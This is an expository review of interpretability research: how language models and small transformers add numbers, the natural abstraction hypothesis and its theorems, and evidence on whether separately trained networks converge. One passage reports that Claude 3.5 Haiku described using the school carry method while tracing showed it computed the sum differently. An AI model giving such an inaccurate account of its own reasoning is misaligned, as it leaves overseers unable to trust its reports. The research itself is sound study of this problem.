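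This evidence has limits. In Llama 3 8B, the swap changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for the units and 33% for the tens, and the rates were lower in the 70-billion-weight version. The groups were also large, and together they included about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer of the smaller model. They also don't seem to handle carrying. When the researchers took the units activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, the model favoured 572, which has the new last digit but not the carry, over 582.

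### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel pathways. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and what amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92.

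The table compares this with the method children learn at school and with the circular code that Kantamneni and Tegmark described.

| Method | Steps for 36 + 59 | What happens to the carry |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1; then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | It moves from the units to the tens |
| Two pathways | The sum is near 92 and ends in 5, so it is 95 | The estimate of size includes it |
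| Circular code | The sum is at position 1 on the period-2 circle, 0 on the period-5 circle, 5 on the period-10 circle and 95 on the period-100 circle | The small circles drop it and the period-100 circle keeps it |

The two pathways have much in common with the circular code. The last-digit pathway and the period-10 circle both track the last digit, and the period-100 circle carries information about size. All three methods use the fact that the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers being added, but they differ in how they find the rest of the answer.

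The circular code may also make some mistakes more likely than others. Suppose a model scored each answer by adding up its cosines on the four circles, as the network for addition modulo 113 does with its key frequencies. The right answer, 95, would score 4. The answer 94 would score only 1.12, because it is on the opposite side of the period-2 circle, but 85 would score 3.81, because it differs from 95 only on the period-100 circle. A small disturbance would therefore be more likely to change the tens digit than to shift the answer by one.

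Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B sums of seven numbers and found a similar pattern in its wrong answers, most of which were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. They concluded that the model has a separate circle for each decimal digit, a slightly different arrangement from the helix. They could read every digit of a number correctly from such circles about 91% of the time. When they moved one digit halfway round its circle, the model produced the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but the model probably stores numbers in other ways too.

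### The model's explanation of its own addition

When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the computation for this prompt and again found the two pathways, so the model had not used the school method it described. Training on human text had taught it how people explain addition, which is a different skill from adding.

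The reply passes the first two tests of readability, since a person could have written it and anyone can follow it. It fails the last one because it doesn't match what the network did. A reader who relied on it would make wrong predictions, for example that disrupting the carry would make the tens digit wrong. The two pathways are also easy to follow once explained, but people had to extract them from the network.

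The last-digit table is a general procedure that the model also uses where a reader would not think to look for arithmetic. The part for 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of publication follows from the volume number and the year the journal began, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers substituted the part for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

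The tracing method replaces parts of the model with a more readable network trained to imitate them, and this network may divide the computation differently from the original. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on an older model, GPT-2 Small, using sentences about a war that began in a given year and ended in a later one. It found components that favoured later years, as expected, but some of them favoured late years almost regardless of when the war began, unlike the neurons that earlier researchers had found in the same model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, substituting one part of the table for another gives direct evidence that the table affects the answer, but the exact division into pathways is less certain.

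### Months, hours and base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) now gives the most detailed account of how a language model adds. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, but Llama-3.1-8B doesn't get its answer by moving six places round it.

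They showed this by moving activations between tasks. When they copied the relevant activations from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. Over 60% of such transfers from month questions gave the expected sum or a number exactly 100 above it. An error of 100 fits the circular code, since 14 and 114 have the same position on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. The model used the same mechanism for weekdays and hours. On some questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had often found the correct sum, 30, and only failed to convert it to a month.

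Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Each neuron works mainly with one period. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while keeping only these neurons in that layer's MLP gave 86%. The smaller circles help the model distinguish neighbouring numbers. When the researchers switched off the two neurons for odd and even, the model gave more probability to answers next to the correct one.

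Goodfire, an interpretability company that took part in this work, calls the mechanism a general-purpose addition module. The company suggests that a limited number of weights encourages training to reuse one mechanism for related tasks. If so, a simplicity pressure produced a procedure that is partly familiar, since people who number the months may also convert August to 8 and 14 to February. Hardly anyone would use the model's method for the step in between, which involves several circles.

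The account is still incomplete. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to about ten times their natural size to control the model's answers through them. They also did not work out how the model converts 14 to February.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained the same model only to make its number circles more regular. Its accuracy on month questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly more than the 71.9% it reached when trained on the correct answers. But when they copied the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy was only 37.3%. The training must have also changed something outside the circles that the model needs in order to use them. The circular code was accurate enough to guide the training, but it did not explain why the training worked.

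### Small transformers that carry

Small transformers that receive each digit separately can learn something much closer to the school method. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained two-layer transformers to add numbers of five, six or ten digits. The networks learned to add each pair of digits and keep the last digit of the result, as children do. They also learned to sort the pairs by what they contribute to carrying:

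- If a pair adds up to 10 or more, it always produces a carry.
- If it adds up to 9, it produces a carry only when it receives one from the right.
- If it adds up to 8 or less, it never produces a carry.

In 36 + 59, the units add up to 15 and produce a carry. The tens add up to 8, so the carry makes them 9 and goes no further. In 55555 + 44445, the last pair of digits adds up to 10 and every other pair adds up to 9, so the carry passes through the whole number and the answer is 100000.

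The main difference from the school method is the order of work. Children start on the right and write the first digit of the answer last, but the networks have to produce that digit first. They therefore need to work out the whole chain of carries before they write anything, as would a person reading out the answer from left to right while adding.

Quirke and colleagues found this algorithm in all seven of the addition networks they trained, which differed in number length, random seed and other settings. The networks made at most one error in a million. An earlier one-layer network had reached about 99% accuracy but failed on long chains of carries such as 77778 + 22222. Testing all ten billion sums of two five-digit numbers is impractical, so the researchers listed the possible kinds of carry chain and checked that the circuit handled each. This gives their account better coverage than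 any account of how language models add. They identified the algorithm only after their first two hypotheses failed when tested.

Their training data included extra examples of rare carry chains. These examples put more pressure on the networks to generalize than ordinary text does, and may be one reason these networks handle carrying so reliably.

### What makes the procedure look human

Separate digits seem to lead small transformers to a human-looking procedure, but they can't be the whole explanation. Levy and Geva found nearly the same digit circles in Mistral 7B, which has a separate token for each digit, as in Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for each number up to 999. Llama must have learned about decimal digits from something other than its tokens.

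In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested several possible causes. They first showed that waves alone are weak evidence of a useful number code. Waves of period 2, 5 and 10 appear in every language model they examined, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in text, probably because people favour round numbers. So they also tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored about 0 after training on the same text, although its waves were stronger. Adding shortcut connections between the LSTM's layers largely fixed this, so the architecture matters.

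A usable decimal code also depends on how people use numbers in context. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each passage with those from another, the transformer's score fell to 29. When they drew every number at random according to how common it was, the score fell to 0, but the waves remained.

Fu and colleagues then trained transformers only on addition. Networks trained on numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, learned clear codes for remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. Networks trained on numbers of up to three digits, each a single token, did not learn these codes. Their solutions varied with the training method and the random start, and one run never generalized. The researchers attribute the difference to wrap-around, which is needed to add long numbers in pieces because the last three digits of the answer are a sum modulo 1,000.

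The base determines which circles appear. Networks trained on addition in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15, which correspond to 2, 5 and 10 in base 10. Networks trained in base 16 learned no such code, and their waves had no consistent relation to the base. Fu and colleagues attribute this to 16 being unlike 10 and 15 in that it cannot be written as a product of smaller numbers that share no factor other than 1. Human notation can therefore lead a network to a decimal code, but people choose a base for reasons unrelated to how easily it splits into circles.

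The order in which a network writes its answer also affects what it has to compute. Baeumel and colleagues examined Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes one digit at a time, when it was about to write the hundreds digit. They found a large group of neurons for the hundreds and a smaller one for the tens, perhaps to check for a carry, but none for the units. Models that write the whole number as one token also learn from human text, but they have to compute all three digits at once.

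## The natural abstraction hypothesis and its theorems

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that learners will come to share people's concepts because the world itself makes some concepts more useful than others. This gives a more general reason to expect readable concepts than the examples of language models' addition, which human notation helped to shape, and the small networks, whose tasks people chose. It would apply even to a network that never saw anything people wrote. John Wentworth has developed the hypothesis since about 2020, mainly in posts on LessWrong.

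An abstraction, in this sense, is a summary that discards most of the information about a system and keeps what helps predict other things. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but its effect on the next gear depends almost entirely on its angle of rotation. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. The mouse would gain nothing by tracking the cat's individual hairs, because their movements never affect it in a way it could predict.

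In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point to everyday evidence that people share such summaries. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, far too few to rule out everything else it might mean, so they must have singled out most of the likely meanings before they heard it. The paper also cites the human-readable structure that researchers have found inside neural networks, and signs that separately trained networks resemble one another.

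### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis combines several claims. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, lists three:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer variables than the system itself holds the information that is relevant far away.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.
- Human-compatibility: these are the summaries people use in everyday thought and language.

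The first claim can be true without the others. The world might have good summaries, but each learner might find a different few of them. Learners might also converge on summaries that people do not use. One commenter on a later post by Wentworth expects very powerful AI systems to model the world in similar ways that all differ from the human one.

In 2023, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan published a long analysis and critique of Wentworth's work that divided the hypothesis more finely. One of the resulting claims is that natural concepts form a roughly discrete set. An observer can estimate a gear's rotational speed ω and temperature T from almost any part of it, and can therefore estimate any combination of the two, such as ω²T. A learner that tracked only such a combination would have a concept that people lack, so the hypothesis requires that learners favour ω and T themselves.

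They also claim that general-purpose learners can acquire any natural concept once they need it. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they quickly form one when they first encounter it. If this holds for both AI systems and people, people should be able to learn a network's unfamiliar concepts. Wentworth makes an exception for concepts too large to fit in a human brain.

### Mediation and redundancy

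Natural latents are Wentworth and Lorell's attempt to state precisely which concepts learners should share. A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain its observations. Two learners, Alice and Bob, may use completely different latents to predict the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The theorems concern when Bob's latents must contain Alice's.

The definition has two conditions. A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if it explains all the dependence between them, so that someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁:

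P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

If X₁ and X₂ are two sets of rolls of a loaded die, the die's bias mediates between them. One set helps predict the other only because it gives information about the bias.

A latent Λ′ is redundant if each part of the world is enough to determine it:

Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

In a photograph of a red bicycle, for example, one can tell the bicycle's colour from any small patch of its frame. The colour probably doesn't mediate between the patches, since they also share other things, such as the lighting.

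A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and speeds of all the molecules in two well-separated regions. A measurement in either region gives almost exactly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. Temperature also mediates, because molecular collisions are chaotic and the detailed state of one region therefore reveals practically nothing about the other beyond the temperature they share.

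Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both observables, and the observables are independent once that value is fixed.

### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The main theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. Intuitively, both parts of the world contain the information in Λ′, and any information they share has to pass through Λ.

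The exact case has a short proof. When the value of Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. By redundancy, both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself. A variable can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary, so each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

Real concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. It measures errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing one part of the world, and the mediation error is the dependence between the parts that Λ leaves unexplained. The uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after learning Λ is then at most

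mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is approximately redundant, because both batches usually give the same one, though they may differ when the coin is nearly fair.

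A batch of 1,000 flips reveals the bias to within about 0.03. The majority is therefore in doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06. The uncertainty is then roughly one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits (0.058 by exact calculation). By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The actual figure is about 0.04, so the bound is loose but still informative.

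### Guaranteed translation

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant by definition. Bob's latents mediate, so by the theorem they determine Alice's. Alice can therefore be sure that Bob's model contains her concept without knowing anything else about how Bob thinks. If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same two parts of the world, each latent determines the other.

Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can choose any latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. X₁ itself qualifies, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it, and X₂ qualifies for the same reason. If Alice's latent must be a function of any latent Bob might choose, it must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

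The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about the rest of the world.
- They agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂.
- Each learner's latents explain all the dependence between the two parts.

A neural network that reads X₁ and predicts X₂ as well as possible meets the third assumption, because its prediction depends on X₁ only through its activations. But this standard is easy to meet. A complete recording of every molecule in one region of the gas also counts as a latent. The theorem correctly implies that this recording determines the temperature, but the recording is not a readable account of temperature.

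The theorem also doesn't show that learners will represent a natural latent separately. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons why they often might, though these are informal arguments rather than theorems about training. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to pass its information through a narrow channel should tend to keep the latent and drop the rest. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that must work despite losing any single input should tend to track it. The first reason relies on a simplicity pressure, and the second on something close to a generalization pressure.

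### Natural latents in modular addition

Modular addition is a useful test of the definitions because researchers know a lot about how networks learn it. Suppose a and b are independent, each is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 112, and c is their sum modulo 113.

If a, b and c are three separate observables, they have no natural latent. A natural latent would have to be a function of a alone and also of b alone. Since a and b are independent, it would be independent of itself and therefore constant. But a constant can't mediate between the three numbers, because they depend on one another, with any two determining the third.

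Allowing small errors does not help. If a and b each leave at most ε bits of uncertainty about a latent, the latent contains at most 2ε bits, and its mediation error is at least log₂ 113 − 6ε bits. With ε = 0.1, the latent leaves at least 6.2 of the 6.8 bits of dependence unexplained.

If the whole question (a, b) is one observable and the answer c is the other, then the sum modulo 113 is a natural latent. It is redundant because it can be computed from either observable, by adding a and b or by reading off c. It also mediates, because fixing the sum fixes the answer, which makes the question and answer independent given the sum.

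The answer is also the only natural latent, except for versions that rename its values. Any natural latent must be a function of the answer. If it gave two different answers the same value, the question would still determine which of the two was right, so the latent would not mediate.

The natural latent depends on how the variables are divided into observables. If one observable is a and the other is the pair (b, c), the natural latent is a, because subtracting b from c gives a.

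| Observables | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| a, b and c separately | none |
| (a, b) and c | the sum |
| a and (b, c) | a |
| b and (a, c) | b |

The facts of arithmetic are the same in every row, so much of the result depends on the agreed division. For a network that reads a question and predicts the answer, the natural division is between the question, (a, b), and the answer, c. By the translation theorem, any such network that always predicts correctly must have activations that determine the sum.

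Nanda and colleagues' network nearly meets this condition, as do the networks that use the Pizza algorithm. A person who adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 when necessary meets it exactly, as does a program that looks up each of the 12,769 answers in a table. They all share a variable but have no common procedure.

Learners needn't share an encoding either. There are 113! ways to rename the possible sums (a 185-digit number), and every renaming is an equally natural latent. One is the ordinary numeral, and another is the position of the hand on the frequency-14 dial, where every sum has its own mark because 113 is prime. Most of the others are scrambled lists, like the labels in Gu and colleagues' tables. The theorem therefore concerns which variables learners share and doesn't restrict how they encode or compute them.

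A network that adds correctly clearly contains the sum in some form, but working out how it computed the sum was hard. The natural abstraction hypothesis could be entirely true without making that easier.

### The 2023 critique and later work

Jenner, Lang and Chan had raised the problem of encoding in their critique. Their example was a one-way permutation, which scrambles a message in a way that is easy to carry out and reversible in principle, but practically impossible to undo. The original and scrambled messages determine each other, so they are equivalent by the measures of information theory, but the scrambled one is useless on its own. The critics argued that when people hope a network shares their concepts, they mean that translating between its concepts and theirs would be fairly easy.

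Wentworth agreed completely and named encoding as the main thing to work on next. The 2025 theorems are still only about information. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a post on the same theory, explains that "determined by" means only that almost no uncertainty remains. This definition does not limit how much computation it takes to remove the uncertainty.

The critics also objected that the definitions depend on the choice of variables. They imagined two particles that are either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it, so each particle's position reveals which side the other is on. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, which contain no redundant information. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, which gives learners a strongly preferred way to divide the world into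 parts. Jenner was unconvinced, since physicists routinely use centres of mass. The 2025 paper explicitly assumes that the learners agree on the division.

Locality helps even less with mathematical concepts. A reader of the critique asked where the number three is in a room with a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water. The number of objects can't be inferred from any one of them, so it is not redundant over them. Modular addition poses the same problem when a, b and c are separate observables, because the relation involves all three together.

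Later work has answered two other complaints more fully. The first was that Wentworth's early theorems mostly described what happens at infinite distance, whereas people use concepts at ordinary distances. A gear's rotation, for example, matters to someone standing next to it but is irrelevant in another galaxy. The second was that several results had only sketched proofs. The theorems in *Natural Latents* apply to finite systems, state their errors in bits and have complete proofs.

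A related conjecture concerns stochastic natural latents, a looser kind defined by three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. The conjecture is that wherever one of these exists, a natural latent of the stricter kind also exists, with comparable errors. Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty and then published their own proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred and Jeremy report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they worked through this proof for about 20 hours, hoping to improve the error bound, and found a fatal flaw. A new proof appeared in August 2026. The translation theorem does not rely on the conjecture.

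The conjecture matters for experiments because the looser kind is easier to search for in a dataset. A researcher can look for three variables that mediate between one another and then compute the quantity they share. However, the critics' complaint about the lack of experiments remains largely unanswered. Wentworth had announced a programme of empirical tests two years before they wrote, but by then had carried out only simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the topic full-time. Most of the output it lists is theoretical.

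Another reviewer of the critique argued that the theory should draw on learning theory, because it makes a claim about what all learners come to know. Learning theory studies how many examples and how much computation it takes to learn something, but natural latents are defined without reference to either. In modular addition, for example, the sum is the natural latent no matter how little of the addition table a network has seen, yet networks trained on too little of the table never learn to add.

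### Wentworth and Yudkowsky on alien concepts

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky over AI risk to this hypothesis. Yudkowsky had written that the contents of a network are probably too alien to translate into human thinking. Wentworth gives this view only a 10–20% chance of being basically right.

Wentworth argues that if the natural abstraction hypothesis were false, nobody could be confident that an AI system had understood an instruction as intended. A system that aimed to keep humans around might replace people with something that fit its own idea of a human and took fewer resources. Even with better methods, interpretability would find only rough correlations that fail in new situations. Wentworth would then consider a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable.

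This extreme case assumes that no faithful translation of human concepts exists. Wentworth considers it more realistic that a translation would exist but be very long in the system's own terms. As an example, Wentworth imagined a system that simulates the world at the level of quantum physics. It would predict better than any system that uses concepts such as people and companies, so training would not push it toward those concepts.

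The translation theorem does little to solve this problem. If such a simulation mediates between two parts of the world, it determines every natural latent over them, including any that people use, but the theorem sets no limit on the length of the translation. The same difficulty arose with Kolmogorov complexity, where the constant that separates two languages can contain everything a reader finds hard.

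A commenter objected to the assumption of equal predictions. People's concepts belong to a model of the world that makes a certain number of errors, and a powerful system might need different concepts to make far fewer. The theorem still applies to any part of the world that both predict equally well, such as the temperature of a gas. It doesn't cover the parts that the system predicts better, which are where people would most want to learn from it. Another commenter replied that a system trained on huge amounts of English is under strong pressure to develop a good translation between its own concepts and English ones.

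Yudkowsky replied the day after the post appeared, taking a more moderate position than the essay had. In a comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he expected an AI's concepts to overlap somewhat with human ones where they serve purely to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons there. He expected less overlap for concepts about possible actions, and much less for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, a system that never experiences effort might have no notion of "easy to understand", or might have seven categories for the methods that solve a problem. Human values are reflective in this way too, and Yudkowsky worried more about them than about electrons.

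About a year and a half later, Wentworth agreed that an AI system would not use the concept "easy to understand" the way people do. The concept might still be natural for any system that has to predict people, but the system would use it to model them, not to guide its own thinking. Wentworth also said that the first uses for such a system should be in science and engineering, which hardly need reflective concepts.

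The two therefore disagree less about electrons than the original statements suggest. Their remaining dispute matters for readability, which is itself a reflective concept because it depends on the reader's habits and memory as well as on the algorithm. The physical world may push a network towards the concept of an electron, but nothing outside human minds would push it towards arranging its computations so that people can follow them.

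*Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, disputes the convergence claim more broadly. <br>

### Olah's curve

Chris Olah's conjecture falls between these positions, because under it networks can share human concepts at some levels of ability and not at others. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) describes the conjecture as a curve of readability against model strength. The simplest models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are harder to read, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. Readability then rises until about human level, as models become able to express the real concepts, and falls again as their concepts become alien.

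The main evidence came from image recognition. Olah found InceptionV1, a network from 2014, easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker one from 2012. Olah later commented that a network that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard to understand with one. Larger networks for such tasks are perhaps slightly easier, and AlexNet is noticeably easier still.

In the same comment, Olah warned people not to take the curve too seriously. It came from a talk in about 2017 and was a vague intuition based on informal, unsystematic observations. Olah also listed other possible explanations for the rise. Weaker networks may have memorised more of their training data, which seems to make their features harder to interpret. They may also rely more on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several.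 Or the pattern may be specific to vision. For language models, Olah thought superposition was the main factor.

If superposition explains the dip in the curve, the weaker networks may have had good concepts that were hard to separate, and the later rise would not be evidence that stronger networks think more like people. Daniel Filan made a similar point in a review of Hubinger's post. People have concepts that other people understand easily, but neuroscientists still struggle to recover them from the wiring of a brain. A network could likewise share every human concept and remain unreadable at the level where researchers can inspect it.

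The falling end of the curve is even more speculative. When someone asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero would be on it, Olah could only guess that it had concepts no human player has, and hoped that people could still understand them with effort. On this view, more alien concepts take more work to master but are still very useful to anyone who masters them. Hubinger suggested that the curve might not fall if AI systems helped people with interpretation.

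Readability also can't depend on strength alone, since Wu and colleagues' explanation fitted some permutation networks much better than others that were equally accurate.

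## Whether separately trained networks come to share representations

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that separately trained learners will come to share concepts. Researchers can test part of this prediction by comparing networks' representations. A network's representation of an input is the list of activations it computes from that input. Researchers give two networks the same set of inputs and check whether the inputs that have similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. They don't compare the lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length and the tenth number in one has no particular connection to the tenth in the other.

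### Counting shared neighbours

Much of the recent evidence comes from a measure called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, researchers list the k inputs whose representations are closest to its own in the first network, then do the same for the second. The score is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common.

Suppose a vision model receives five photographs and a language model receives their captions. The table gives each item's two nearest neighbours, closest first.

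| Item | Vision model | Language model | Overlap for k = 1 | Overlap for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 0 | 1 |
| wolf | dog, cat | cat, dog | 0 | 1 |
| cat | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 0 | 1 |
| car | lorry, cat | lorry, wolf | 1 | ½ |
| lorry | car, cat | car, wolf | 1 | ½ |
| Average | | | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Both models separate animals from vehicles, but they differ in which animals they place closest together. The score is higher with k = 2 because it mostly reflects the broad groups. Chance also contributes more, since neighbours picked at random would score 0.25 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2.

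### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data, for different purposes, or from different kinds of input. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. The paper compares images and text to those shadows.

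Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones differed more from one another. They then compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images. But the highest similarity score was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was due to noise or a real difference.

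Huh and colleagues suggested three reasons why separately trained networks come to share representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on varied tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Networks also favour simple solutions, and the researchers think larger networks do so more strongly. Generalization and simplicity pressures would therefore push networks towards similar representations.

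They also worked out an idealised case, in which a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under certain conditions, its best solution gives observations a and b the similarity

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) · P(b))] + constant

For example, if umbrellas and rain occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 4 plus the constant. If every event produces exactly one image and one caption, two images occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so a network trained on the images learns the same similarities as one trained on the captions.

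Real images and captions share only some of their information. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph fully conveys a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions raised the agreement between language and vision models, as their account predicts.

### Scores that rise with network size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. One cause affects measures that use the similarities between all pairs of inputs, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA):

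CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ · ‖K_B‖)

K_A is a table of how similar each pair of inputs is in network A's representation, adjusted so that each row and column averages zero. K_B is the corresponding table for network B. The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator rescales it so that identical tables score 1.

If two unrelated networks each represent n inputs by d random numbers apiece, their expected score is about d/(d + n). With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 numbers for each, that is about 0.5. Real activations are less random, but wider networks still tend to get higher scores by chance. Nearest-neighbour overlap hardly has this problem. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, its chance score is about 0.01, however wide the networks are.

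The other cause is the choice of layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. They did this many times and found the threshold that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. This threshold becomes the new zero:

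calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if the result is negative

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The more capable models increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. They therefore proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhood relationships.

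But the calibration may remove too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, traced the loss of the CKA trend to the step that calibrates the best match over all layers. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this step changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, halfway through the network or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend. They conclude that whether networks converge in their global arrangement is still an open question.

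### Shared links and matching distances

Of Gröger and colleagues' two main measures, nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by introducing a global measure that ignores exact distances.

Their measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. In the example with five items, the vision model's tree could link dog–wolf, wolf–cat, cat–car and car–lorry. The language model's could link dog–cat, cat–wolf, wolf–lorry and lorry–car. The trees share two of their four links, so the overlap is 0.5. In the same 204 pairs of models, this overlap also generally rose with model size after calibration.

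You and colleagues then required distances to match as well. They gave each shared link the weight

exp(−|ln d_A − ln d_B| / τ)

where d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two networks, each measured relative to that network's typical distances. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If a link is 10% longer in one network, it counts as 0.91 of a match when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost nothing when τ is 0.01. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained.

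| τ | Nearest neighbours | Spanning trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline was inevitable, because stricter weights can only lower the score. But the advantage of larger models also shrank as the test became stricter, which is more informative. The models seem to converge much more on which things to group together than on how far apart those things are.

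The evidence that this convergence is global is weaker. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared between the trees of vision and language models, so the spanning-tree score mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score for k = 1. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these shared links grows with model size.

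### Coarse categories and fine detail

Agreement between a vision model and a language model on an input's nearest neighbours depends on how many inputs there are to choose from. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 captioned images to 15 million. The overlap between the two models' 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Agreement between models that process the same kind of input stayed stable.

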